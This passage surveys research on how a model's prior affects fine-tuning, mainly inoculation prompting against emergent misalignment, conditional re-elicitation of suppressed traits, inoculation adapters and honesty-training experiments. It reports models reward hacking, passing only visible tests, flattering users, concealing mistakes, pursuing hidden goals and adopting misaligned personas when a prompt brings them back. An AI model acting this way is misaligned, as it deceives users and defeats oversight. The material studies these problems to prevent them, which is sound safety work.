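A KL penalty and a bonus for correct answers can work together, as they did in the theorem-proving experiments. The penalty limits how far the reward can move the model overall, while the bonus moves probability from common correct answers to rare ones.

How much of each a developer needs depends on how far the reward can be trusted. The response with a prior of 0.01 and a reward of 1 could be a correct proof that the model rarely finds, or a strange text that fools the reward model. In either case, the penalty holds it to 7% at $\beta = 0.5$. This is useful if the reward is wrong, but if the reward is right, it suppresses good answers and slows learning. In experiments on image generators, *GARDO* (2025) found that training without the penalty produced high rewards but poor scores for variety and for quality measures outside the reward. A selective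 penalty that adapts during training matched the speed of training without one and still limited exploitation of the reward. A penalty may also be worth keeping to limit forgetting.

The penalty is less reliable at preventing narrowing, although Rafailov and colleagues give this as one of its purposes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent narrowing if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to $\beta$. For example, if two equally likely strategies earn 0.9 and 0.8 on average and $\beta$ is 0.02, the optimal policy uses the better one 99.3% of the time. In their experiments, accuracy eventually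 collapsed in Qwen and Phi models even with a KL penalty.

A novelty bonus is safest when the check is as strict as a proof checker. With a weaker check, such as a few tests for a computer program, some of the improbable answers that pass will be exploits, and the bonus would increase their reward.

It can also make a model worse at the task it trains on. In the experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, the checkpoint that did best on mathematics solved 46% of bridge-building puzzles on the first attempt, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 79.5%. It did worse on one of the other three kinds of puzzle and better on two. Trying alternatives lowers accuracy when the model's usual approach is nearly always right, and a user who sees only one answer gains nothing from the variety.

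## Making an unwanted trait expected during training

Surprisal depends on the prompt, so a developer can make a training response less surprising by changing only the prompt. Inoculation prompting uses this to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait. The developer adds to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the trait, fine-tunes the model on the original responses, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

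Suppose a response has a log-probability of −60 nats without the instruction and −45 with it. The instruction adds 15 nats, making the response about 3.3 million times as likely, and training no longer has to supply that increase. The remaining 45 nats include whatever else the response teaches, such as a skill the developer wants the model to learn.

How much the instruction weakens the update depends on which tokens it makes more likely, and by how much. Raising a key token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers its surprisal by 4.5 nats and shrinks the residual from 0.99 to 0.10. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.009 also lowers surprisal by 4.5 nats, but the residual stays above 0.99.

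The instruction $s$ also changes the context in which the model learns. In Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, the effect on an ordinary prompt $x'$ becomes

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x')\, K\big(x', (s, x)\big)\, r\big((s, x), y\big)$$

The instruction can shrink the residual $r$, because the model now expects the trait. It can also shrink the similarity term $K$, because the training prompts no longer resemble the prompts the model will see in use. Any unusual text could shrink $K$, whether or not it mentions the trait. Much of the debate about inoculation prompting concerns how much of the results each effect explains.

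### Two tests of the method

Two groups published papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on general chat questions. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals.

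In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Using the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it when tested without the prompt.

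The content of the instruction mattered. In training on the insecure code, telling the model in a prompt that its code often has subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed to do this, as did a meaningless marker. All of these prompts made the training context differ from the test context, so that difference alone can't explain the result.

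Tan and colleagues then tracked the Spanish and capitals experiment while training Qwen2.5-7B. At intervals, they used a neutral system prompt to measure the log-probabilities of ten responses that showed only one of the two traits. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the log-probability of English in capitals rose almost to zero, while that of ordinary Spanish text soon levelled off. This confirms which trait the model learned as a default, but it doesn't measure how surprising the training responses were with and without the instruction.

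Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether an instruction works better if it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. They tried a range of instructions in several settings and correlated how strongly each one produced the behaviour beforehand with how well it worked.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to coding problems | Passing only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
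| Scores for restaurant reviews | Scoring a review higher if it mentions ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Answers to users' arithmetic | Agreeing with wrong solutions | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Persuasive Reddit replies | Harassment | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

Unrelated instructions, such as to answer in English, worked much worse than the good inoculation prompts in all of these settings. On the restaurant reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

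The prediction failed for Qwen 2 7B on the coding problems. None of the four instructions made the model cheat before training, yet after training with two of them, it solved more problems correctly than it had at the start, even though every solution in the training data was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that this model ignored the instructions because it had not been instruction-tuned. Alternatively, the instructions may have made hacked solutions more probable, but not enough for them to appear in samples. Log-probability contrasts could show such a change.

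Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### Explaining away a concept

Bhalla and colleagues treat inoculation prompting as one of several ways to remove a single concept from what training teaches. They start from the optimum under a KL penalty and split the reward into separate concepts:

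$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x, y) + \text{constant}$$

Here $c_i$ is a score for how clearly the response shows concept $i$, such as politeness or the use of tables. A prompt $P_u$ explains away an unwanted concept $u$ if its log-probability contrast follows the score for that concept:

$$\lambda \log c_u(x, y) \approx \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid P_u, x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

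Subtracting this from the target leaves $(1/\beta - \lambda)\log c_u$ for the model to learn. If $\lambda$ equals $1/\beta$, this term is zero and training doesn't teach the trait. With a weaker prompt, the model still learns part of the trait, and with a stronger one, training pushes the model away from it.

In DPO, a prompt that makes the trait expected doesn't reduce the initial loss if the developer gives it to both the trained model and the base model when computing the loss. The implicit rewards then start at zero, just as they would without the prompt, although the prompt can still change the gradient.

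Bhalla and colleagues apply the same idea in three other ways. They steer activations towards the concept during training, correct the reward by subtracting the concept's score, and filter the data by removing tokens or whole examples in which the concept accounts for the preference.

They first tested all four methods by planting five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait only in the chosen response. The goblin data made the model mention goblins in half of its answers on a set of standard benchmarks. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, but filtering tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality.

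The results were less clear for traits already in Dolci, a public preference dataset. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds often declined too. DPO on Dolci also made models comply with harmful requests more often. Only reward correction countered this fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and often none at all, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the reported comparison.

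Bhalla and colleagues also targeted four narrower habits: flattering users who ask about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing benchmark questions and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best method for each reduced the habit on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. They attribute such failures to their assumption that concepts are independent. Flattery about physics, for example, is hard to separate from flattery in general, which the model had learned before DPO.

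### Learning the trait only in certain contexts

A model may seem free of a trait because it has learned to show that trait only when the prompt resembles the training prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and argue that it accounts for part of the apparent success of inoculation prompting. They tested seven setups, most from the two original papers. In several, training with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus, also weakened the traits the model later showed without that prompt. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

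Rephrasing the instruction thousands of ways restored at least some of the wanted trait in most setups, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted trait too. If inoculation worked only by making the unwanted trait expected, varying the wording should do little to weaken the suppression, as long as every version asks for the trait equally clearly. However, irrelevant prompts did not suppress anything in the Spanish and capitals experiment, and most results came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke accept that inoculation has a real effect of its own, but could not determine its size.

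Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that irrelevant prompts had much less effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and had a language model rate how evil its later answers were. Compared with a model trained without an added prompt, the evil rating was 97% as high after training with random sentences and 95% as high with neutral instructions. But most of the evil that remained after inoculation disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. Whether an irrelevant prompt seems to work may therefore depend on what else changes between training and testing.

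Grant and colleagues also found that inoculation is stronger when every training example uses the same prompt. Without inoculation, a model trained on flattering answers scored 94.1 out of 100 for flattery. Choosing at random among three inoculation prompts for each example reduced the score to 41.1, and using a single prompt throughout reduced it to 5.6 on average.

The suppressed trait can come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

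In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 examples whose answers fit Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

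The models trained without inoculation never gave that name under the same prompt, so training must have tied the persona to the prompt. A request for an unexpected character probably does little to make those particular answers likely. Most of the residual would then remain, and the model would learn the persona in the context of the prompt.

Internal activations are a better guide than wording to which prompts bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, using the malicious-assistant prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. They then compared each model's activations under various test prompts with its average activations on the training prompts.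 The more similar the activations, the more misalignment the test prompt tended to cause, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for the two models. For text similarity, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations, but slightly negative for text. This fits the role of the similarity term, which depends on how the model processes a prompt. But the study is correlational, so similar activations may not cause the trait to return.

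The same split between training and testing appears in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem when the inoculation prompt was present, and almost never without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches the model an invented token, instead of using ordinary words, to mark the training context. All three test prompts containing the token still increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the inoculated model to give its normal, harmless responses even when the inoculation prompt is present.

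### Inoculation without a prompt

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a low-rank adapter:

1. Train an adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, and train a second adapter on the main data while the first is attached.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter supplies the trait during the second step, which lowers the initial loss on the main data, so training pushes the second adapter less toward learning the trait. The training prompts can be the same as those used in deployment, with no special wording for the model to associate with the trait. After this two-step training, prompts that negated or resembled an inoculation prompt brought the trait back much less often, and more weakly, than they did after inoculation prompting.

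Adapters can also supply traits that no prompt produces. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French, although the training data contained no unencoded French, and it did not reliably learn the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, while inoculation prompting did not.

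This answers part of the conditionalization critique, because suppression does not require a distinctive training prompt. The adapter is still present during training and removed before use, so the model could learn to depend on it. Users can't restore the adapter with a prompt, but some prompts might produce similar activations.

Averaged over nine setups, the basic adapter method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but retained less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did. A version that learns when to apply each adapter kept more of the wanted traits, but it also allowed more of the unwanted ones and left more prompts that could bring them back. The confidence intervals are wide, so adapters' average advantage over other methods is uncertain.

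### What still depends on the prior

Tan and colleagues changed which answers a model was likely to give to a prompt, without changing the prompt. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. The Bob prompt now prevented the model from learning to answer in Spanish by default about as well as directly asking for Spanish did, although it had not worked before the first stage. Unusual context alone can't easily explain this change, because the prompt and the training answers were the same in both cases. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect, so a learned association does not always work as well as a plain request.

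Dubiński and colleagues varied the surprisal of the training responses instead. They had five models write false answers to 5,062 trivia questions and ranked the five answers to each question by surprisal under the model to be trained. They then trained a separate copy of that model on the answers at each rank, with an inoculation prompt that described giving wrong answers as a game. When the test also included this prompt, misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 0.2% for the least surprising answers to 8.7% for the second most surprising, then fell to 7.4% for the most surprising. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% for the least surprising answers to 15.8% for the second most surprising.

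Without inoculation in training, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the same test prompt was between 18% and 25% at every rank, with no upward trend. The residual may explain the difference. Without an instruction, a deliberate falsehood is so improbable that its residual is close to 1 whoever wrote it. With the instruction, the residual can be small for some falsehoods and large for others. But the lower ranks were mostly the model's own answers and the higher ranks mostly other models', so style and the kind of falsehood changed along with surprisal.

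Training a model on its own answers did not reliably prevent misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt was restored. In a similar experiment, Dubiński and colleagues discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", because training on unfiltered samples would hardly change the model. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. For Qwen3-32B, the source made almost no difference (12.0% and 12.1%). With another filter, Qwen3-32B's rate was 2.3% after training on its own answers and 11.5% after training on GPT-4.1's.

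The first filter kept 22% of Qwen3-32B's answers and the second kept 45%. When a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of a model's samples, the distribution of kept samples has a KL divergence of $-\log a$ from the model, which is about 1.5 nats for the first filter and 0.8 for the second. Qwen3-32B's own answers were therefore closer to its prior under the second filter, where they caused less misalignment.

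Lower surprisal is not necessary for protection, though. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers, but activation steering could raise it and still protect the model. The direction of the residual may explain why. Suppose 70% of the training responses show a trait, and consider how often the model expects it:

| Training condition | Expected rate of the trait | Average surprisal (nats) | Average push towards the trait |
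|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40% | 0.79 | +0.30 |
| Inoculation prompt | 65% | 0.62 | +0.05 |
| Strong steering | 99% | 1.39 | −0.29 |

Strong steering makes the model predict the trait more often than it appears in the data. This makes the data more surprising, so training pushes the trait down. Measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this pattern. Steering reversed the part of the gradient that strengthened the evil trait, while inoculation prompts only brought it close to zero.

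This would also explain why steering worked better on models that already had the trait. When Grant and colleagues trained an evil model on more malicious answers, its evil score was 61 points lower with steering than with ordinary training, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation prompts. But the gradient along this one direction is only part of the mechanism, since removing it from training weakened the protection from steering and left the protection from inoculation prompts intact.

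## Experiments that separate the prior from the content

Many of the experiments so far changed both what the training text said and how much the model expected it, so they can't show which change caused the results. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that a model's more probable answers are more often correct in some datasets and less often correct in others. Choosing training text by surprisal can therefore also change how much of it is correct.

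### An ideal test

An ideal test would use two lessons, such as a sound method and a flawed one, and write each in two versions, one that the model is likely to produce and one that it is unlikely to produce. Comparing the two versions of one lesson would show the effect of the prior, and comparing the two lessons at equal surprisal would show the effect of the content. The researchers would separately measure the size of the change (how far the model's predictions move), its direction (which behaviour becomes more likely) and its breadth (how much it affects responses to unrelated prompts).

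Real experiments only approximately separate the prior from the content. Rewriting a surprising fact to make it more predictable also changes the words, and an inoculation prompt keeps the words but changes the context. Training the model on something else beforehand can change the similarity term as well as the probabilities.

### Sound and flawed solutions with equal surprisal

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept average surprisal almost constant while varying the quality of the reasoning. They had Gemma-2-27B solve competition mathematics problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They also asked the model for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on each dataset. The starting loss is the average surprisal at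 the beginning of training.

| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.86 | 17% |
| Gemma, right final answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Gemma, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| Gemma, 25% completely flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Gemma, 50% completely flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| Gemma, 75% completely flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| Gemma, all completely flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

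Gemma's solutions all had about the same starting loss, but accuracy after fine-tuning on them ranged from 8% to 23%. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 12% of the problems without worked examples, so the content of the solutions determined whether training helped or harmed. The human solutions were much less probable under the model than Gemma's correct ones, yet training on them gave accuracy only six points lower. The average loss can hide differences, though, because a false lemma may contain a few tokens with very low probability.

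To vary the prior while keeping the content fixed, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% in Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% in Gemma-2-9B. But perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, so the paraphrases may have helped for another reason, such as a clearer layout. With 500 test problems, the three-point gain in Gemma-2-2B could also be due to chance.

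Solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful training data. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained separate models on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 incorrect ones. Training on the incorrect solutions produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on the correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base improved even on the problems it had trained on, by 21.5 percentage points with incorrect solutions and 23.3 with correct ones. Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six of ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers, and fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with right answers.

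Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to work through problems step by step. In line with this, training only on problems that a model already solved at least seven times out of eight helped almost as much as training on 3,000 random ones. Correctness matters more in Countdown, where every operation must be exact. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% on Countdown after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones from the same teacher.

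Yu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed how much surprising tokens affect the update. They replaced the standard loss, $-\log p$, with $-p$, which changes the size of the gradient on the observed token's logit from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. This improved results when models were trained on short solutions, which averaged 426 tokens, but made them much worse with long ones, which averaged 9,062 tokens and often contained words like "wait" and "alternatively". After training on the long solutions with $-p$, two of the models wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 13,000 and 14,000 under the standard loss. Surprising tokens therefore seem to matter more in long solutions. However, they used the same learning rate for both losses, and tuning each separately might have narrowed the gap.

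### Why another model's chat answers can lower ability

Training can also damage a skill unrelated to the text. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that require long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training prompts made no difference.

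Qwen models got worse even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitation of weaker teachers can't be the whole explanation. High surprisal is not a good explanation either. The perplexity of a teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage, and lists of three-digit numbers from a teacher had higher perplexity but did much less harm. A student trained on a mix of data with two different tags in the system prompt lost ability under only one of them, whereas random noise added to the parameters by training would have affected both.

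They concluded that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for example, normally format their mathematics in LaTeX, but stopped after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A few samples of the student's own earlier chat answers, again unrelated to mathematics, usually restored most of its performance. Starting its solutions with text from the original model also helped. Models that reason before they answer lost less ability if the training covered only their answers. Adding ten of the teacher's answers to the training prompt, as a form of inoculation, protected some students, while ten answers from a different model protected none.

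The relevant part of the prior here is the model's habits, which average perplexity measures poorly. The number lists probably did little harm because the similarity term was small. The experiments don't fully separate the prior from the content, because different teachers also gave different answers. In a closer comparison, student models wrote their own training answers in a pirate's voice, then trained on them without the pirate instruction. This did little harm except to instruction following, so an unusual tone alone doesn't explain the damage.

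A smaller experiment measured alignment. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, paired either with the dataset's answers, which came from stronger models, or with answers Llama had written itself. GPT-4o then graded each fine-tuned model's replies to questions designed to reveal misalignment, with 100 as the best score.

| Training answers | Alignment | Coherence |
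|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| From stronger models | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| From the model itself | 87.9 | 92.3 |

The gain from self-written answers is surprising, because training a model on its own samples should on average leave it unchanged. Eight passes through the same answers may have made the model's most typical replies more likely. Much of the higher alignment score also seems to reflect better attention to the prompt. The two sets of answers differed in content as well as familiarity, and the experiment used only one small model. The confidence intervals come from repeated grading, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

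Training on behaviour that a model already shows can still change what it does elsewhere. In another set of experiments, prompts told a large Qwen model to answer in the language named by a tag. The tag in the training prompts always named English, and the model already complied more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on another model's English answers, it answered in English even when the tag said Spanish. Across many such tests with the same learning rate and number of steps, training on the model's own answers had this kind of effect less often than training on another model's answers. But small details could reverse the result. For example, when the training tag said Spanish and the test tag said English, the model kept following the tag.

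### Own and planted mistakes in honesty training

Surprising examples can also teach a useful behaviour more broadly. Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. In each training conversation, the model answers a question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether it lied. In one version, the wrong answer was an option the model had never chosen in ten attempts, and in the other it was the model's own mistake. Both versions used the same questions and format, so the comparison comes close to the ideal test.

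Training on planted mistakes generalized much further than training on the model's own mistakes. When a system prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, the model trained on planted mistakes confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference was 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes. The model trained on planted mistakes was also much more likely to reveal a hidden goal, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor.

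However, the model trained on planted mistakes made far more factual errors. On new questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained on its own mistakes and 9% for the original model. This is probably because it was trained on the planted answers as well as the confessions, so it learned to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. The two versions therefore teach slightly different things, since confessing to a planted answer means admitting a lie rather than an error.

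The residual doesn't explain why planted mistakes generalized better. Chaurasia and colleagues compared two sets of the model's own mistakes, with average probabilities of 0.13 and 0.65. The residuals would be about 0.87 and 0.35, yet training on either set made the model nearly equally good at admitting hidden goals. Training on planted mistakes worked far better, although their residual can't exceed 1. The experiments used one model and mostly one random seed, so other researchers still need to confirm the difference.

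*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a model that reasons about audio. Training on synthetic examples of wrong reasoning helped more than training on the model's own errors. The synthetic examples had a surprisal of 2.51, compared with 0.77 for the model's own. The paper suggests that a model's own errors offer little new information and may reinforce bad habits. But the model's own errors were also available for fewer questions, which could account for some of the difference.

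### Emergent misalignment depends on the data and the prior

The main concern in emergent misalignment is how broadly it spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers about one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and for one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then tested them on all twelve combinations of subject and task. Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks with the same subject. It also depended on the test prompt, because a question about a risky investment leaves more room for harmful advice than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

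To control what the model knew beforehand, Askin and colleagues invented an artificial language and trained a small model on it from scratch. Each task had two coherent kinds of answer, which they labelled "aligned" and "misaligned", although neither was inherently worse. After pre-training, they taught the model to give aligned answers for every task in every subject, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one subject.

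Misalignment spread further across subjects when the model had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task relies on the same computations in every subject, so a change in one affects the others. Pre-training mattered mainly for hard tasks. When the share of misaligned answers in pre-training rose from 32.5% to 100%, the increase in misalignment on other subjects stayed between 15 and 18 percentage points for the easiest task, but rose from about 7 to 15 points for the hardest.

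This experiment keeps the fine-tuning examples the same and changes the model's earlier training, so it tests the prior more directly than rewriting a text does. A behaviour spread further if the model had seen more of it before, which points the opposite way from the Outlandish experiments, where improbable keywords spread furthest. Earlier exposure may have strengthened the connections between subjects, which would increase the similarity term even if the examples were less surprising.

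Askin and colleagues also separated the text from the training target by having one misaligned teacher supply the token probabilities for text that another model wrote. The next table shows how often Qwen3-14B students then gave misaligned answers, averaged over four test combinations.

| Teacher's bad training | Medical tutoring model wrote the text | Sports summary model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
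| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The teacher's probabilities mattered far more than who wrote the text, but the choice of prompts also affected how much misalignment passed to the student. In Llama-3.1-8B, distillation on general prompts led to misaligned answers 71.5% of the time, compared with about 30% for distillation on mathematics problems.

Training on text close to the student's prior did not protect against misalignment. On the general prompts, on-policy distillation produced a misalignment rate of 67.2%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B, removing misaligned samples before each update did not reduce the transfer. Reversing misalignment was easier, as fine-tuning on good answers from almost any combination brought it close to zero, possibly because the original models had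 already received extensive safety training.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that overlap between a model's activations on training and test prompts, measured before fine-tuning, helps explain how aligned its answers are afterwards. The learning rate seems less useful here than in the dispute over forgetting, since none of the 29 schedules tested improved alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

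### How many bits training has to supply

The prior also determines how much a model still has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and the same set of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes each answer using the model's current probabilities, so sending it takes as many bits as the answer's surprisal. Both then train their copies on that answer before she sends the next one, so they end up with the same trained model.

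Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits Alice sends, minus the number that the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the parameters before training on example $i$, $\theta^*$ is the final parameters, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average surprisal of new answers in bits. If four answers take 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the final model needs 0.5 bits for each new answer, the EDL is 10 − 2 = 8 bits. If the answers are random coin flips, each takes 1 bit both before and after training, so the EDL is zero, and surprisal alone can't distinguish this case from the first.

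A single example can supply many bits. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts the answer that occurs. That answer has a surprisal of 10 bits and identifies the rule, even if it is only a yes or a no.

Donoway and colleagues use EDL to distinguish teaching a skill from eliciting one the model already has. Elicitation takes few bits, because the examples only have to show which skill the task requires. The expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may settle which. As the dataset grows, EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation, but in teaching it may rise at first, because the model can't generalize until it has seen enough parts of the skill.

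*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had a skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach much of its best performance, while teaching a new skill took orders of magnitude more information. In a more direct test of the prior, Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts parameters instead of bits, and reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

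EDL measures only the size of the change, so a harmful habit and a useful skill can have the same EDL. It leaves out spillover because the new answers come from the same kind of data as the training examples. It also depends on the training algorithm, and learning an answer format can distort it early in training. Researchers can compute EDL only after a training run, so they can't use it to screen data in advance, as they can with surprisal.
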